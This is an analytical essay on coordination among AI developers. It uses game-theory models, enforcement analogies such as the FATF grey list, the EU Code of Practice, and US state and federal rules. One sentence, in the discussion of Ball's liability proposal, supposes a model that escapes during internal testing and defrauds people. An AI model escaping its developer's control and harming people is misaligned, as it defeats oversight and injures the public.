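Two developers, Alder and Birch, are competing for a prize of 10. Each can comply with a shared safety standard, which costs 1, or cut corners, which costs nothing. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one cuts corners, it wins 80 per cent of the time because it finishes sooner. Cutting corners also leads to accidents that hurt the whole industry's reputation, so if either developer does it, both lose an amount D.

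If both comply, each can expect half of 10, minus the cost of 1, which is 4. If Alder alone cuts corners, it can expect 8 − D, and Birch can expect only 2 − 1 − D. If both cut corners, each can expect 5 − D.

| | D = 2 | D = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 4 each | 4 each |
| Only one cuts corners | 6 for the one that does, −1 for the other | 3 for the one that does, −4 for the other |
| Both cut corners | 3 each | 0 each |

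With D = 2, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Alder does better by cutting corners whether Birch complies (6 against 4) or cuts corners (3 against −1). Birch reasons the same way, so each ends up with 3 when they could have had 4 by both complying. Even if Alder knew for certain that Birch would comply, Alder would still cut corners to get the 6.

With D = 5, this is an assurance game. Alder prefers to comply if Birch does (4 against 3) and to cut corners if Birch does (0 against −4). Both will therefore comply if each has credible knowledge that the other will. If Alder thinks Birch will comply with probability p, complying is worth 4p − 4(1 − p) and cutting corners is worth 3p, so Alder should comply only if it is more than 80% confident that Birch will.

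The game changes from one type to the other at D = 4. Below D = 1, both developers are better off if both cut corners, so neither benefits from the standard.

### Adding a reviewer and a penalty

Suppose D is again 2 and a developer caught cutting corners incurs a penalty of 10. The expected penalty is 10 times the chance of detection.

| Chance of detection | Cutting corners when the other complies (complying pays 4) | Cutting corners when the other does too (complying pays −1) | Result |
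|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 2 | Still a prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0 | Assurance game |
| 0.5 | 1 | −2 | Complying is always better |

The D = 2 payoffs stay the same if a reviewer catches every cheat but can't penalise any of them, or if the fine is huge but nobody checks. In theory, a bigger penalty can make up for weak detection, but at a detection rate of 10 per cent it would have to exceed 40, four times the prize, before complying was always better. A company might go bankrupt before paying that much.

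Review without a penalty is more useful when D = 5, because it can supply the missing confidence. It can also help at D = 2 if the developers play many rounds. Suppose each complies until it catches the other cheating, and then cuts corners forever. A developer that cheats gains 2 once (6 instead of 4) and loses 1 in every later round (3 instead of 4). Neither gains by cheating if the chance of another round is always at least two in three. The rival's retaliation serves as the penalty, though somebody still has to detect the cheating. Retaliation may not deter a developer that expects to automate its own research soon, because it may think the current round is the last one that matters.

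### Two published models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which developers choose how careful to be. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

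In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. But with n teams, it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Teams are therefore less careful when there are more of them or enmity is greater, and more careful when μ is higher, which means that skill matters more relative to risk-taking.

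The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take risks.

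This counts against peer review less than it seems to, because the information in the model is about how capable the teams are, while a reviewer of safety practices mostly reports how careful they are. Ideally a review would reveal how careful a team is without revealing how capable it is, but that is hard to do. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before was a safety finding, but every competitor could also use it to judge how far ahead Anthropic might soon be.

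The model has no agreements, penalties or second rounds. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, add these. Two developers race over many rounds. A safe developer pays a cost and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves faster, but may lose everything it has won in a disaster. If the unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast, there are three possibilities:

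- When the risk of disaster is below about 33 per cent, the developers are collectively better off taking the risk.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent they would be better off if both were safe, but each is tempted to race.
- Above 78 per cent they choose safety without any rules.

Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other to act safely. The promise binds only if both make it, and either the partner or an outside institution slows down a developer that breaks it. Developers may refuse to promise and take risks openly without punishment. In simulations where 100 developers tended to copy the more successful ones, the best strategy in the lower part of the middle range was to promise, act safely if the other side also promised, punish those who broke their promise, and race against anyone who refused to make one. Punishing all risk-takers, whether or not they had promised to be safe,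 also suppressed risks that were worth taking.

The result is encouraging but relies on strong assumptions. In the model, nobody can cheat secretly. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers made promises and broke them. A disaster destroys only the reckless developer's own gains, and the calculation excludes harm to anyone else, which is why a 30 per cent chance of disaster can count as worth taking. Developers choose whether to sign the commitments, but Han and colleagues suggest enforcing them with legal contracts, so they would not be soft law. A contract between competitors to go slower could also easily violate antitrust law.

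They also mention the Windfall Clause, a proposal for developers to agree in advance to share extreme profits with society. This would shrink the prize, but in the game with D = 2, Alder and Birch would have to give away 7 of the 10 to turn the dilemma into an assurance game, which is probably more than their investors would accept.

### Promises that ask for little

Parties keep most international agreements most of the time, even though the models seem to predict that companies will often break their promises. Abram and Antonia Chayes thought that when states break a treaty, it is usually because the wording is vague or they lack the means to comply, so clarification and practical help should work better than punishment.

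George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states choose which agreements to sign, and may mostly sign ones that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom call an agreement deep if it moves states far from what they would have done without it, and shallow if it hardly moves them. States can typically gain more by cheating on deeper agreements, so those agreements need more enforcement. High compliance with shallow agreements is therefore no evidence that deep ones would survive without enforcement.

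The same thing happens in the game if Alder and Birch agree on a standard that is a tenth as demanding. Complying reduces a developer's payoff by 0.1, and cutting corners alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 53 per cent. Before any loss from accidents, a cheat now gains 0.4 instead of 4. With the same penalty of 10, a reviewer who catches one cheat in twenty takes away 0.5 on average, which is enough to make both comply. Under the full standard, the reviewer had to catch more than 40 per cent of cheats, so someone who only counted compliance would think the weak standard was more successful.

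The record on AI fits this argument fairly well. Most of the Seoul signatories published a safety framework, which takes some staff time. Anthropic, which could have lost the lead by pausing, withdrew its promise to pause and faced no formal penalty. Its later restraint was also quite shallow, by one estimate. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calculated that a six-week delay to one large training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. He estimated that waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, if Anthropic did so every time. He considers both steps worthwhile.

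An experimentalist could reply that participants can start with a shallow promise and deepen it as they learn. But a deeper promise also gives them more to gain by cheating, so the detection rate or the penalty has to rise as well. Peer review may well improve detection from one round to the next, but there is less reason to expect the penalty to grow unless someone arranges it.

### What the rivals say they would do

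In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One copy has 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several founders of Anthropic. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

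Competing AI developers may be in an assurance game rather than the prisoner's dilemma described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In both games, a developer that complies alone does badly. If it were sure that its rivals were complying too, it would comply in an assurance game but still defect in a prisoner's dilemma. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary, which would help a great deal in an assurance game but not much in a prisoner's dilemma.

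Anthropic has described its own preferences as those of an assurance game. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, the company wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes this pledge and Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone, which was that doing so "would change who the front-runner is" and little else.

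A company in a prisoner's dilemma would have every reason to write the same thing, since it gains if the others believe it and slow down. What a company is willing to pay for is better evidence than what it writes. In this respect the September essay by Anthropic's chief executive was more convincing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators verify what each company does.
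2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and made the second depend on other companies and government support. This offer of conditional restraint resembles the strategy that did best in Han and colleagues' model. Giving evaluators real access helps a company that wants others to trust it and would hinder one that planned to cheat, so it signals that the company intends to comply. The signal is weaker the more the company controls what the evaluators see and publish.

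OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day and said his company would match the commitment on evaluators, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also expressed support. At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with the limit rising as safety methods improved. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, OpenAI wants to measure intelligence by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so outsiders can hardly compare their results. For now, the proposal includes no reliable way to detect whether a company has exceeded the limit and does not specify what would happen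 if one did.

OpenAI had once made a more radical promise in its Charter, which commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence first (quoted in Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a sincere promise like this would bring enmity close to zero and remove most of the reason to race. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious enough to qualify.

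Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe how a conditional pause might work. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once the model meets agreed safety thresholds. Felstead points out that the commitments, notices and checks that make such a pause credible would also help a plaintiff prove that competitors had agreed to restrict output.

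In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month halt to training. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer stopped. Felstead thinks this was because none of them could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei instead says that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach safety researchers much. If Amodei is right, the letter's failure is only weak evidence about what developers would do now, although people sometimes take it as proof that nobody will pause.

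### Leaders, followers and open models

Unlike Alder and Birch, real developers do not start level, and a slowdown that keeps everyone in their current position is more attractive to whoever is in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) made a similar point about the June essay, which came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed for that sale.

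The leader can still be sincere. Suppose Alder would win 70 per cent of the time if both complied. Cutting corners while the other complied would raise Alder's chance only to 85 per cent, but would raise Birch's from 30 to 60. With D = 3, if Birch complies, Alder gets 6 by complying and 5.5 by cheating, so it prefers to comply. If Alder complies, Birch gets 2 by complying and 3 by cheating, so an agreement on equal terms would fail. Alder might have to offer Birch something, as the rich countries in the Montreal Protocol did when they paid for poorer ones to switch.

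Developers that publish their weights, such as Cedar, are harder to include because a rule that a closed developer can accept may put them out of business. If Cedar therefore stays outside the agreement, it can weaken the agreement between Alder and Birch. In the assurance game with D = 5, if Cedar's model will cause the loss of 5 whatever Alder and Birch do, each of them gets −1 if both comply and 0 if both cut corners. Complying leaves each worse off by 1 without preventing the loss, so even perfect trust between them would not make it worthwhile. The competitor clauses in some safety frameworks rest on this reasoning, and here too it is weaker for accidents than for misuse.

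Some companies would lose from a slowdown even though they are not racing. UA.News reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Amodei and Altman about the need for one. Nvidia sells AI chips, and fewer new models would probably mean fewer orders.

### Governments that want both safety and a lead

President Trump rejected the slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. The newsletter writer Alberto quotes his reply in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*: "whoever wins AI wins". A government that believes this sees an enormous prize, and in the game a larger prize makes cutting corners more tempting. China was hostile too. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

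Amodei's plan depends on the American lead. He wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and prevent the theft and copying of American models, which would give American companies more time to be careful. But these measures also increase enmity, which makes a race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model and presumably makes his third step harder. Some of this may be unavoidable, because a government that gave up its lead to show goodwill would be taking a large risk on a rival it cannot yet inspect.

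Sources disagree about how much the US could reduce AI risk by using its lead over China to proceed more cautiously. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead, so the US would probably need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious, and if the talks failed he would resume as slowly as the US could without losing. Alberto considers China too far behind to be a threat, whereas Axios describes Chinese open-weight models as closing the gap.

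In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what a lead in AI would consist of, how long it would last, and how it would turn into military power when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why, if AI becomes so powerful that none of those things matter, we should assume the US would still control it. This question is important for anyone who treats the race as a contest with one prize, because if the winner can't control what it has built, the prize may be worth much less than 10 and D much more than 5.

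Even two governments that preferred mutual restraint would need to verify that the other was complying. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic's idea of a verified pause as an extremely complex form of arms control. Each country would have to check several companies in the other, and the access inspectors need to detect a secret training run might also show them how to copy it.

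### Why rivals might comply anyway

In the game, safety only slows a developer down, but Amodei (2026) thinks it also attracts people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this, and that he has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media. He calls this a "race to the top", and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose progress also speeds up everyone else.

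His evidence is his own experience, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may cite whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. He also objects that the strategy draws competitors into both races at once and that the standard at the top is still far too low. Still, Anthropic was ahead commercially in September 2026 while presenting itself as the careful company, so its reputation for safety can't have been a crippling disadvantage.

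In the game, reputation works like a penalty that customers and recruits impose on cheats. With D = 2, that penalty would have to average more than 2 to create an assurance game. Customers also have to find out who is cheating, so review can matter even if the reviewer has no power, as long as the findings reach customers who would take their business elsewhere.

Investors may be more tolerant of delays than executives fear. Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day it announced its delayed training run, according to UA.News. But a broker recommended the shares the same day and they joined a major stock index, so it is unclear how much the delay contributed to the rise. Slower progress may also save developers money, because each new generation of models costs more to train. Those savings would make a joint slowdown easier to maintain, but would also make it look more like a cartel.

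Competitive pressure can outweigh concern for reputation even when lives are at stake. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Boeing had a lot of reputation to lose but presumably expected to get away with it.

Fear of accidents changes the game more directly, because it raises D. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and he supported a slower pace soon afterwards. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports his view that the shift towards safety would be costly but worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies. If a bad accident at one company would make people lose that confidence in all of them, developers that thought D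 was 2 may now think it is closer to 5, and could cooperate without any new penalty.

However, D includes only what the developers themselves lose. If each developer loses 2 in an accident and the public loses 100, the developers are still in a prisoner's dilemma, because the 100 is not part of their payoffs. Liability law could make them bear some of the public's loss, if a court could trace the harm to a particular developer and that developer could afford to pay.

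## The threat of binding law behind voluntary rules

Besides liability, a government can discourage cutting corners with a penalty default, the threat of something worse than the voluntary scheme. But a law that deters a large developer selling in Europe may have no effect on a small developer or a state.

### How a list of countries became a penalty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is probably the best example of soft law that states fear. The G7 set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It issues forty recommendations, such as that banks should check who their customers are. None is legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to following them.

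Experts from other countries review each FATF member. They rate its laws against the forty recommendations, and separately rate eleven outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers. A country with bad enough ratings generally gets a year to fix the main problems. If it fails, the FATF can put it on a public "grey list" and agree an action plan with it. The country leaves the list after it has carried out the plan and inspectors have visited to check.

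Most of the penalty for being grey-listed by the FATF comes from people who took no part in the review. The FATF can't fine anyone, and it doesn't ask banks to apply extra checks to grey-listed countries. Many banks do so anyway because they see the listing as a warning. The EU also draws heavily on the list for its own register of high-risk countries, and European banks must apply extra checks to those countries.

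In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Some of this very large drop may have other causes, since countries tend to be listed when their institutions are already in trouble. A 2016 study of bank payment data by Collin, Cook and Soramäki found a smaller effect. Listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer cross-border payments but sent as many as before, and there was little sign of an effect on trade.

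The threat also changes laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were quicker to make financing terrorism a crime. In 2022 the FATF judged that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but nearly all the countries it had assessed scored low or moderate at getting banks and other firms to prevent laundering. Countries seem to have made the easiest changes before their reviews.

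The pressure is also uneven. For their 2014 book *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman emailed thousands of firms that set up companies, posing as customers, some of them obviously suspicious. Firms in tax havens asked for proper identification more often than firms in rich countries, including the US. Small havens have good reason to fear the list. In 2016 the FATF gave the US its lowest rating on finding out who owns companies but did not list it, while Iceland spent a year on the list from 2019. The US had better ratings overall, so the difference in treatment isn't necessarily favouritism. Still, it is hard to imagine the world's banks treating the US as a risky place to send money.

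### What signing the EU Code gets a company

Developers face the strongest threat of binding law from the EU. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them and respect copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

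The EU AI Act leaves most of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from about a thousand participants. Until formal European standards are ready, a company can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign have to show this some other way, and the Commission has warned that they may get more requests for information. The Commission also takes promises made under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But signing gives no immunity, and only following a formal European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance.

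Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all three chapters of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list of signatories that August. Meta's refusal suggests that not signing was tolerable, at least for a company with plenty of lawyers. The threat comes from the Act itself, which applies to Meta whether or not it signs the Code.

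The safety chapter is more demanding than the American commitments were. A signatory must give its safety framework to the EU's AI Office, normally use outside evaluators, and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. It may go ahead with a model only after determining that the risks are acceptable. The AI Office is supposed to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by mid-2027.

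This arrangement is quite close to the experimentalist cycle. The Act sets broad duties, companies have their own frameworks under it and report regularly, and there is a date for revision. The main gap is peer review, because Alder would send its report to the AI Office and Birch's staff would never see it.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with sales of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion.

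These powers were only four months old in December 2026, too new to judge by fines. The Commission has to send a company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it, and has been slow under similar laws. It fined Apple and Meta in April 2025, about thirteen months after the main duties of the Digital Markets Act began. It fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, almost two years after opening the case. A frontier developer might release several generations of models in that time.

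Companies and governments can also push back. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Weeks after X was fined, the US government barred entry to Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law behind the fine. Both the Commission and the developers know that a large fine on an American AI developer could start a wider dispute.

### What three American states require

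In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of experts for advice. The result was SB 53, a much narrower bill, which he signed in September 2025. An analysis for the California Legislature called it "a very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

New York and Illinois largely followed California's law. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table draws on California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois column follows the engrossed bill, an earlier version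 that may differ in detail from the signed Act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must publish and follow a safety framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

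In each state the attorney general enforces these penalties, and members of the public can't sue under the Act's safety rules.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must follow its framework and may not make materially false statements about whether it does. But the law sets no minimum for what the framework must contain beyond covering these subjects. A developer whose framework requires ten attempts at each hacking puzzle would break the law by allowing only one, but it could first rewrite the framework to require one attempt, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

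A law that holds developers to their own published frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. A careful company with a detailed framework has more promises it could break than a careless one with a vague framework. The law itself does nothing to offset this, though publicity may, since customers and journalists can compare the documents.

The fines are also small. A company with annual sales of $50 billion takes in $1 million in about ten minutes. The smallest company covered by the main duties would lose at most 0.2 per cent of its yearly revenue for one violation in California. A lawsuit by the state would also force a company to hand over documents and worry its investors, but the fine alone would hardly deter a company in a close race with its rivals.

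California requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or some larger catastrophe, and by then a warning would come too late for other developers to use.

Illinois went further by becoming the first state to require audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit the law's most notable addition to the shared template. Under the engrossed bill, the auditor must see unredacted documents, and its pay can't depend on the result. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic might count as such an interest, though the bill doesn't define the term. The developer still chooses its auditor and must publish a redacted version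 of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

Illinois auditors would check whether a company follows the law and its own framework. They would not decide whether the framework is good enough.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) calls the order's review scheme the first federal one for frontier models. The order imposes duties on government agencies but only invites developers to take part.

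The agencies had 60 days to build a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach it. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer may do three things:

- ask whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners
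- help the government choose those partners

A developer that declines breaks no law. The order also states that this part does not authorize mandatory licensing or permits for new models. Because the benchmark is classified, outside experts can't review it the way Birch reviewed Alder's puzzles.

In practice, the government may be pressing developers harder than this. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asserts that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". This claim needs better evidence, because the proposal's summary gives no examples and ARI wants a federal law. If the claim is true, developers face a penalty default that appears in no legal text. They would have good reason to cooperate with officials but no way of knowing which safety practices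 those officials would accept.

### One promise on its way into law

The promise to publish a safety framework has come closer to being fully written into law than any other voluntary promise. It began as one company's policy in 2023 and became a shared promise in Seoul in 2024. In July 2025 the EU Code made the framework a way to show compliance with a binding law. Two months later California made publication compulsory for large developers. Its legislature found that the leading companies had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

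This is roughly how soft law is supposed to work, because California didn't have to invent the ten subjects from nothing.

However, the states made the paperwork mandatory without requiring developers to keep the costly Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too risky. The EU Code has a version of that promise, but the California law does not. The California law requires a developer to explain how it reviews its safeguards when deciding on a release, and it enforces a promise to stop only if the developer has put one in its framework and left it there.

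The EU's Code leaves out a different part of the Seoul commitments, the promise to publish a full framework. It requires companies to give their frameworks to the AI Office, but to publish a summary only where necessary. Mistral signed the Code and had still not published a full framework in June 2026, so it could comply with the Code while breaking its Seoul promise.

Liu compares two older American cases to find out when soft law hardens. In 2014 the standards agency NIST published a voluntary framework for cybersecurity. Officials then built the yearly audits of federal agencies around it, and in 2017 a presidential order gave agencies 90 days to report on how they were using it. Agencies that did badly risked cuts to their technology budgets. Government contractors followed, and states such as Ohio gave companies that used the framework a defence against lawsuits over data breaches. Most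 private companies still have no duty to use it.

President Obama's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights also began as voluntary principles in 2012. A draft law followed in 2015, but companies thought it too strict, campaigners thought it too weak, and nobody in Congress sponsored it. Liu's explanation is that the government could control its own agencies and suppliers in the first case, but not Facebook or Google in the second.

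She concludes that the government should use its position as a large AI customer to influence developers. This seems right for developers that want federal contracts. But two cases, privacy and network security, can't show much, and privacy was also the more divisive issue. A customer can also ask for weaker safeguards, so the threat of losing government business improves safety only to the extent that the government wants safety.

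### Three ways to mix public and private rules

Several proposals try to keep the flexibility of private standards while having the state impose consequences. They differ mainly in whether companies must take part and who judges them.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a scheme that developers could choose whether to join. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that earned a certificate would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. It would lose that protection if it were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body found that it had stopped complying. The commission could revoke the licence of a body that ignored violations.

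Ball thinks courts are bad at writing safety standards. Juries award very different sums for similar harms, lawyers tend to sue whoever has the most money, and only about half of the compensation reaches victims. He also compares AI to electricity and the telephone, whose providers generally don't pay for crimes customers commit using these services. The protection he proposes would not cover a developer whose model escaped during internal testing and defrauded people.

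The plan works only if developers fear lawsuits. Suppose a developer, Alder, thinks misuse of its model has a 1 per cent chance per year of leading to a $10 billion judgment. Protection is worth about $100 million a year to Alder, so it will pay $20 million to be certified. If its lawyers put the chance at 0.1 per cent, protection is worth only $10 million and it won't seek certification. People harmed by a certified company's customers might also get no compensation, however large the harm.

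A legislature could also grant this protection while requiring too little in return. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced that February, would have shielded a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. One way to qualify was to accept the requirements under the EU AI Act's article on codes of practice. A company could thus have gained the protection by signing a voluntary EU code, without an audit like the one Ball wants.

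Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a compulsory system of regulatory markets in 2019 and developed the plan in 2023. The government would decide what outcome it wants and require every developer to hire a licensed private regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving that outcome. For AI misuse, though, somebody would first have to define an outcome that can be measured before a catastrophe happens.

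Competing regulators might also win customers by being lenient. Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled such a market in 2023 and found that paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch is a poor remedy. Companies learn to behave only as well as regulators' current effort requires, so regulators gain little from better methods. The researchers recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money when one misses something it should have caught.

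ARI would make the government the main overseer of developers. Federal examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets a binding minimum, and only the government would ever decide the second question. A standing team would watch each developer, much as the Federal Reserve watches the largest banks. Private verifiers could help once enough good ones exist. In the last phase, two verifiers would examine each risk, and the government would choose one of them. Officials could halt a dangerous model for 72 hours but would need a court's involvement to halt it for longer.

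ARI's plan would close the biggest gap in the state laws, because a company couldn't reduce its obligations by writing a weak framework. The minimum standard would be revised periodically using developers' research and the examiners' findings, which is close to an experimentalist cycle run by a regulator. ARI also insists that safety margins never shrink from one cycle to the next. This would prevent backsliding, but regulators would first have to know the existing margins, which nobody knows for many risks.

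Developers have also made proposals. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines one that OpenAI published in June 2026. It would require large developers to let CAISI test their models before release, but CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests ran past a deadline. Federal law would also replace the state laws. Khan warns that Congress could easily cancel the state laws before CAISI has the methods and staff to test the models, leaving nothing in force. Days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse a deployment that fails.

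When companies ask for a law, the general threat of "regulation" no longer frightens them much, but a particular kind of law still can. OpenAI might well prefer its own proposal to three state laws, so threatening to pass that proposal would not put pressure on it. Anthropic's version would be much less welcome to a company that expected its models to fail.

### Does law freeze bad standards?

The usual objection to turning soft law into binding law is that legislators will lock in standards before anyone knows what good ones look like. Ball points out that earlier rules defined advanced models by the computing power used in training, but developers then found ways to make models much better with extra training afterwards, which some of the rules didn't count. California's law counts that later training too, but its threshold of 10²⁶ operations is still a guess that will become outdated.

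Critics reply that companies can abandon voluntary standards as well as adapt them, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. A law would at least have made the company argue for the change in public, to someone who could refuse it.

But laws can be blocked or weakened too. SB 1047 never took effect, and New York's governor negotiated amendments that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A developer that dislikes SB 53 may reasonably hope that the federal government will get rid of it.

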